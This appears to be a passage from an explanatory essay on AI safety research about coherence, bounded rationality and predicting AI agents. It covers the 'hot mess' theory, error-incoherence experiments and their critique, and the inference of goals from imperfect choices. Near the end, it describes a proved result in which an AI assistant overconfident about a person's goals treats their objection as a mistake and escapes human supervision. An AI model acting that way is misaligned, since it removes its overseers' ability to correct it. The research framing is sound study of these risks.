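
Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, and called this the "hot mess theory of intelligence". People are highly intelligent, for example, but often undermine their own goals. If AI systems are similar, their failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

In a survey, five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and machine learning models by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and noted that people disagreed widely about coherence. People may also find the behaviour of intelligent agents harder to understand and mistake it for incoherence.

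A less coherent agent can still be more effective if it is capable enough. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effectiveness is roughly total capability multiplied by the share the agent applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that applies 80% of them coherently has 8 useful units, while an agent with 100 units that applies 30% has 30.

Hägele and colleagues tested a version of the idea by measuring the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence. They gave several models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Problems that take longer are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same science question or programming task. The longer attempts still had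 higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger transformers reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

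According to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, this measure of incoherence has little to do with what people usually mean by the word. The table gives an example:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Stronger model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 75% |

The stronger model is three times as "incoherent" by this measure, although its error is only a tenth as large and it is more consistent between attempts. One of the paper's researchers replied, agreeing that the word "incoherent" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety. The critique also argues that a small model's bias in the optimizer experiment reflects a lack of ability and is weak evidence about whether a far more capable system would pursue the wrong goal.

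The finding about longer tasks is better supported than the one about size. It also fits *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which reports that agents from 11 model families sometimes failed tasks they could do because they gradually drifted from the usual successful sequence of steps. Even rare errors add up over a long task. An agent with a 1% chance at each step of making an error it never corrects will complete 100 steps without one only about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% if the chance is 0.1%.

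AI agents can nevertheless now finish much longer tasks. Levine reports that in 2019 they completed about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person seconds, and by May 2026 they completed about half of those that would take about sixteen hours. Errors have therefore become rarer or easier to correct, even if those that remain are less systematic.

These results don't conflict with Arbital's claim, because observers can't predict random errors. But the results can't show whether AI systems share human shortcuts, because a shortcut can produce either bias or variance. A planner that always prunes after large losses makes the same mistake every time, which counts as bias, while one that examines a few branches at random makes errors that count as variance.

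### Predicting a planner that takes shortcuts

If an AI system maximized expected utility exactly, an observer who knew its goals and beliefs could predict its choices by working out the best plan. But observers often have only a record of a system's past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an observer can infer from such a record about what the system will do in a new situation.

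In one example, an AI system chooses treatments for patients and has learned how well each treatment works. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Some patients in the original records already had that blood pressure. The records don't show how the other patients would respond to treatment if the drug changed their blood pressure, so the system could predict any response for them and still fit the records.

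An observer can rule out treatment B only if A is better under every belief that fits the records. To find the lowest possible success rate for A and the highest possible rate for B, the observer assumes that A would fail, and B would work, for all the patients whose blood pressure changes. The left-hand column below uses the paper's example, and the right-hand column shows what could happen if most patients already had the relevant blood pressure.

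| | Paper's example | More relevant records |
|---|---|---|
| Already have the blood pressure | 40% | 95% |
| Have it and do well on A | 40% | 90% |
| Have it and do well on B | 20% | 70% |
| Lowest possible success rate for A | 40% | 90% |
| Highest possible success rate for B | 20% + 60% = 80% | 70% + 5% = 75% |
| Smallest possible advantage of A | −40 points | 15 points |

In the paper's example, the system might choose B even if it maximizes expected utility perfectly. But if the observer has the more relevant records, they can be sure that a perfect maximizer will not choose B.

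For a system with limited rationality, Bellot and colleagues require a larger advantage:

smallest possible advantage of A > λ

Here λ is how much better an option has to be before the system reliably prefers it. If another option is 15 points better than B, the observer can still rule out B when λ is 10 points, but not when it is 20. Bounded rationality therefore makes a system harder to predict, even when the observer knows its goal. If the observer knows that the environment has changed but not how, they can't rule out any choice, even for a perfect maximizer.

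A single margin, λ, describes most planning shortcuts poorly. In the six-box task, some volunteers ended up 70 pence worse off because they wouldn't look past a large loss. To allow for this error, an observer would have to set λ to at least 70 pence, and could then no longer rule out many other choices. But an observer who knew that the volunteers stopped searching after large losses could predict the mistake itself. To predict an AI system's errors, researchers similarly need to know how that system searches, because its training and the computation its planning requires may have given it different shortcuts from people's.

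### Inferring goals from imperfect choices

Shortcuts also make it harder to infer what an agent wants. A person who avoids a route with a large loss may dislike losses or may have failed to consider what comes after the loss. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world.

An observer who knows an agent's goal can sometimes infer its beliefs from the point at which it changes its choice. Suppose an agent wants to cure as many patients as possible, and some of them have a hidden condition. Treatment A works only for patients with the condition. The observer knows that the agent expects treatment B to cure 60% of patients without the condition and none with it. The observer gradually raises the share of patients with the condition, and the agent switches from B to A at 50%.

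If the agent is a perfect maximizer, it must believe that A cures 60% of patients with the condition, the rate that makes the two treatments equally good. But if it reliably notices only differences of more than 10 percentage points in the overall cure rate, it could believe any figure from 40% to 80%. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that extends this method to much more complicated environments. The error in the inferred beliefs depends on how far the agent's choices fall short of the best ones, and grows in proportion to the shortfall when it is small.

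AI systems that try to learn what people want face the same difficulty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models an AI assistant that learns a person's goals from their choices and can either act or leave the decision to them. The paper proves that when the person's rationality is limited, the assistant will remain under human supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what the person wants. An assistant that takes its best guess as certain may treat the person's objection as another mistake.

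Benavoli and colleagues also show that a person can look irrational without taking any shortcut. If someone can't compare two options but has to choose one, they may choose differently when asked again. The same could be true of language models in forced-choice experiments, so inconsistent answers don't necessarily mean that the model failed to work out what it prefers.
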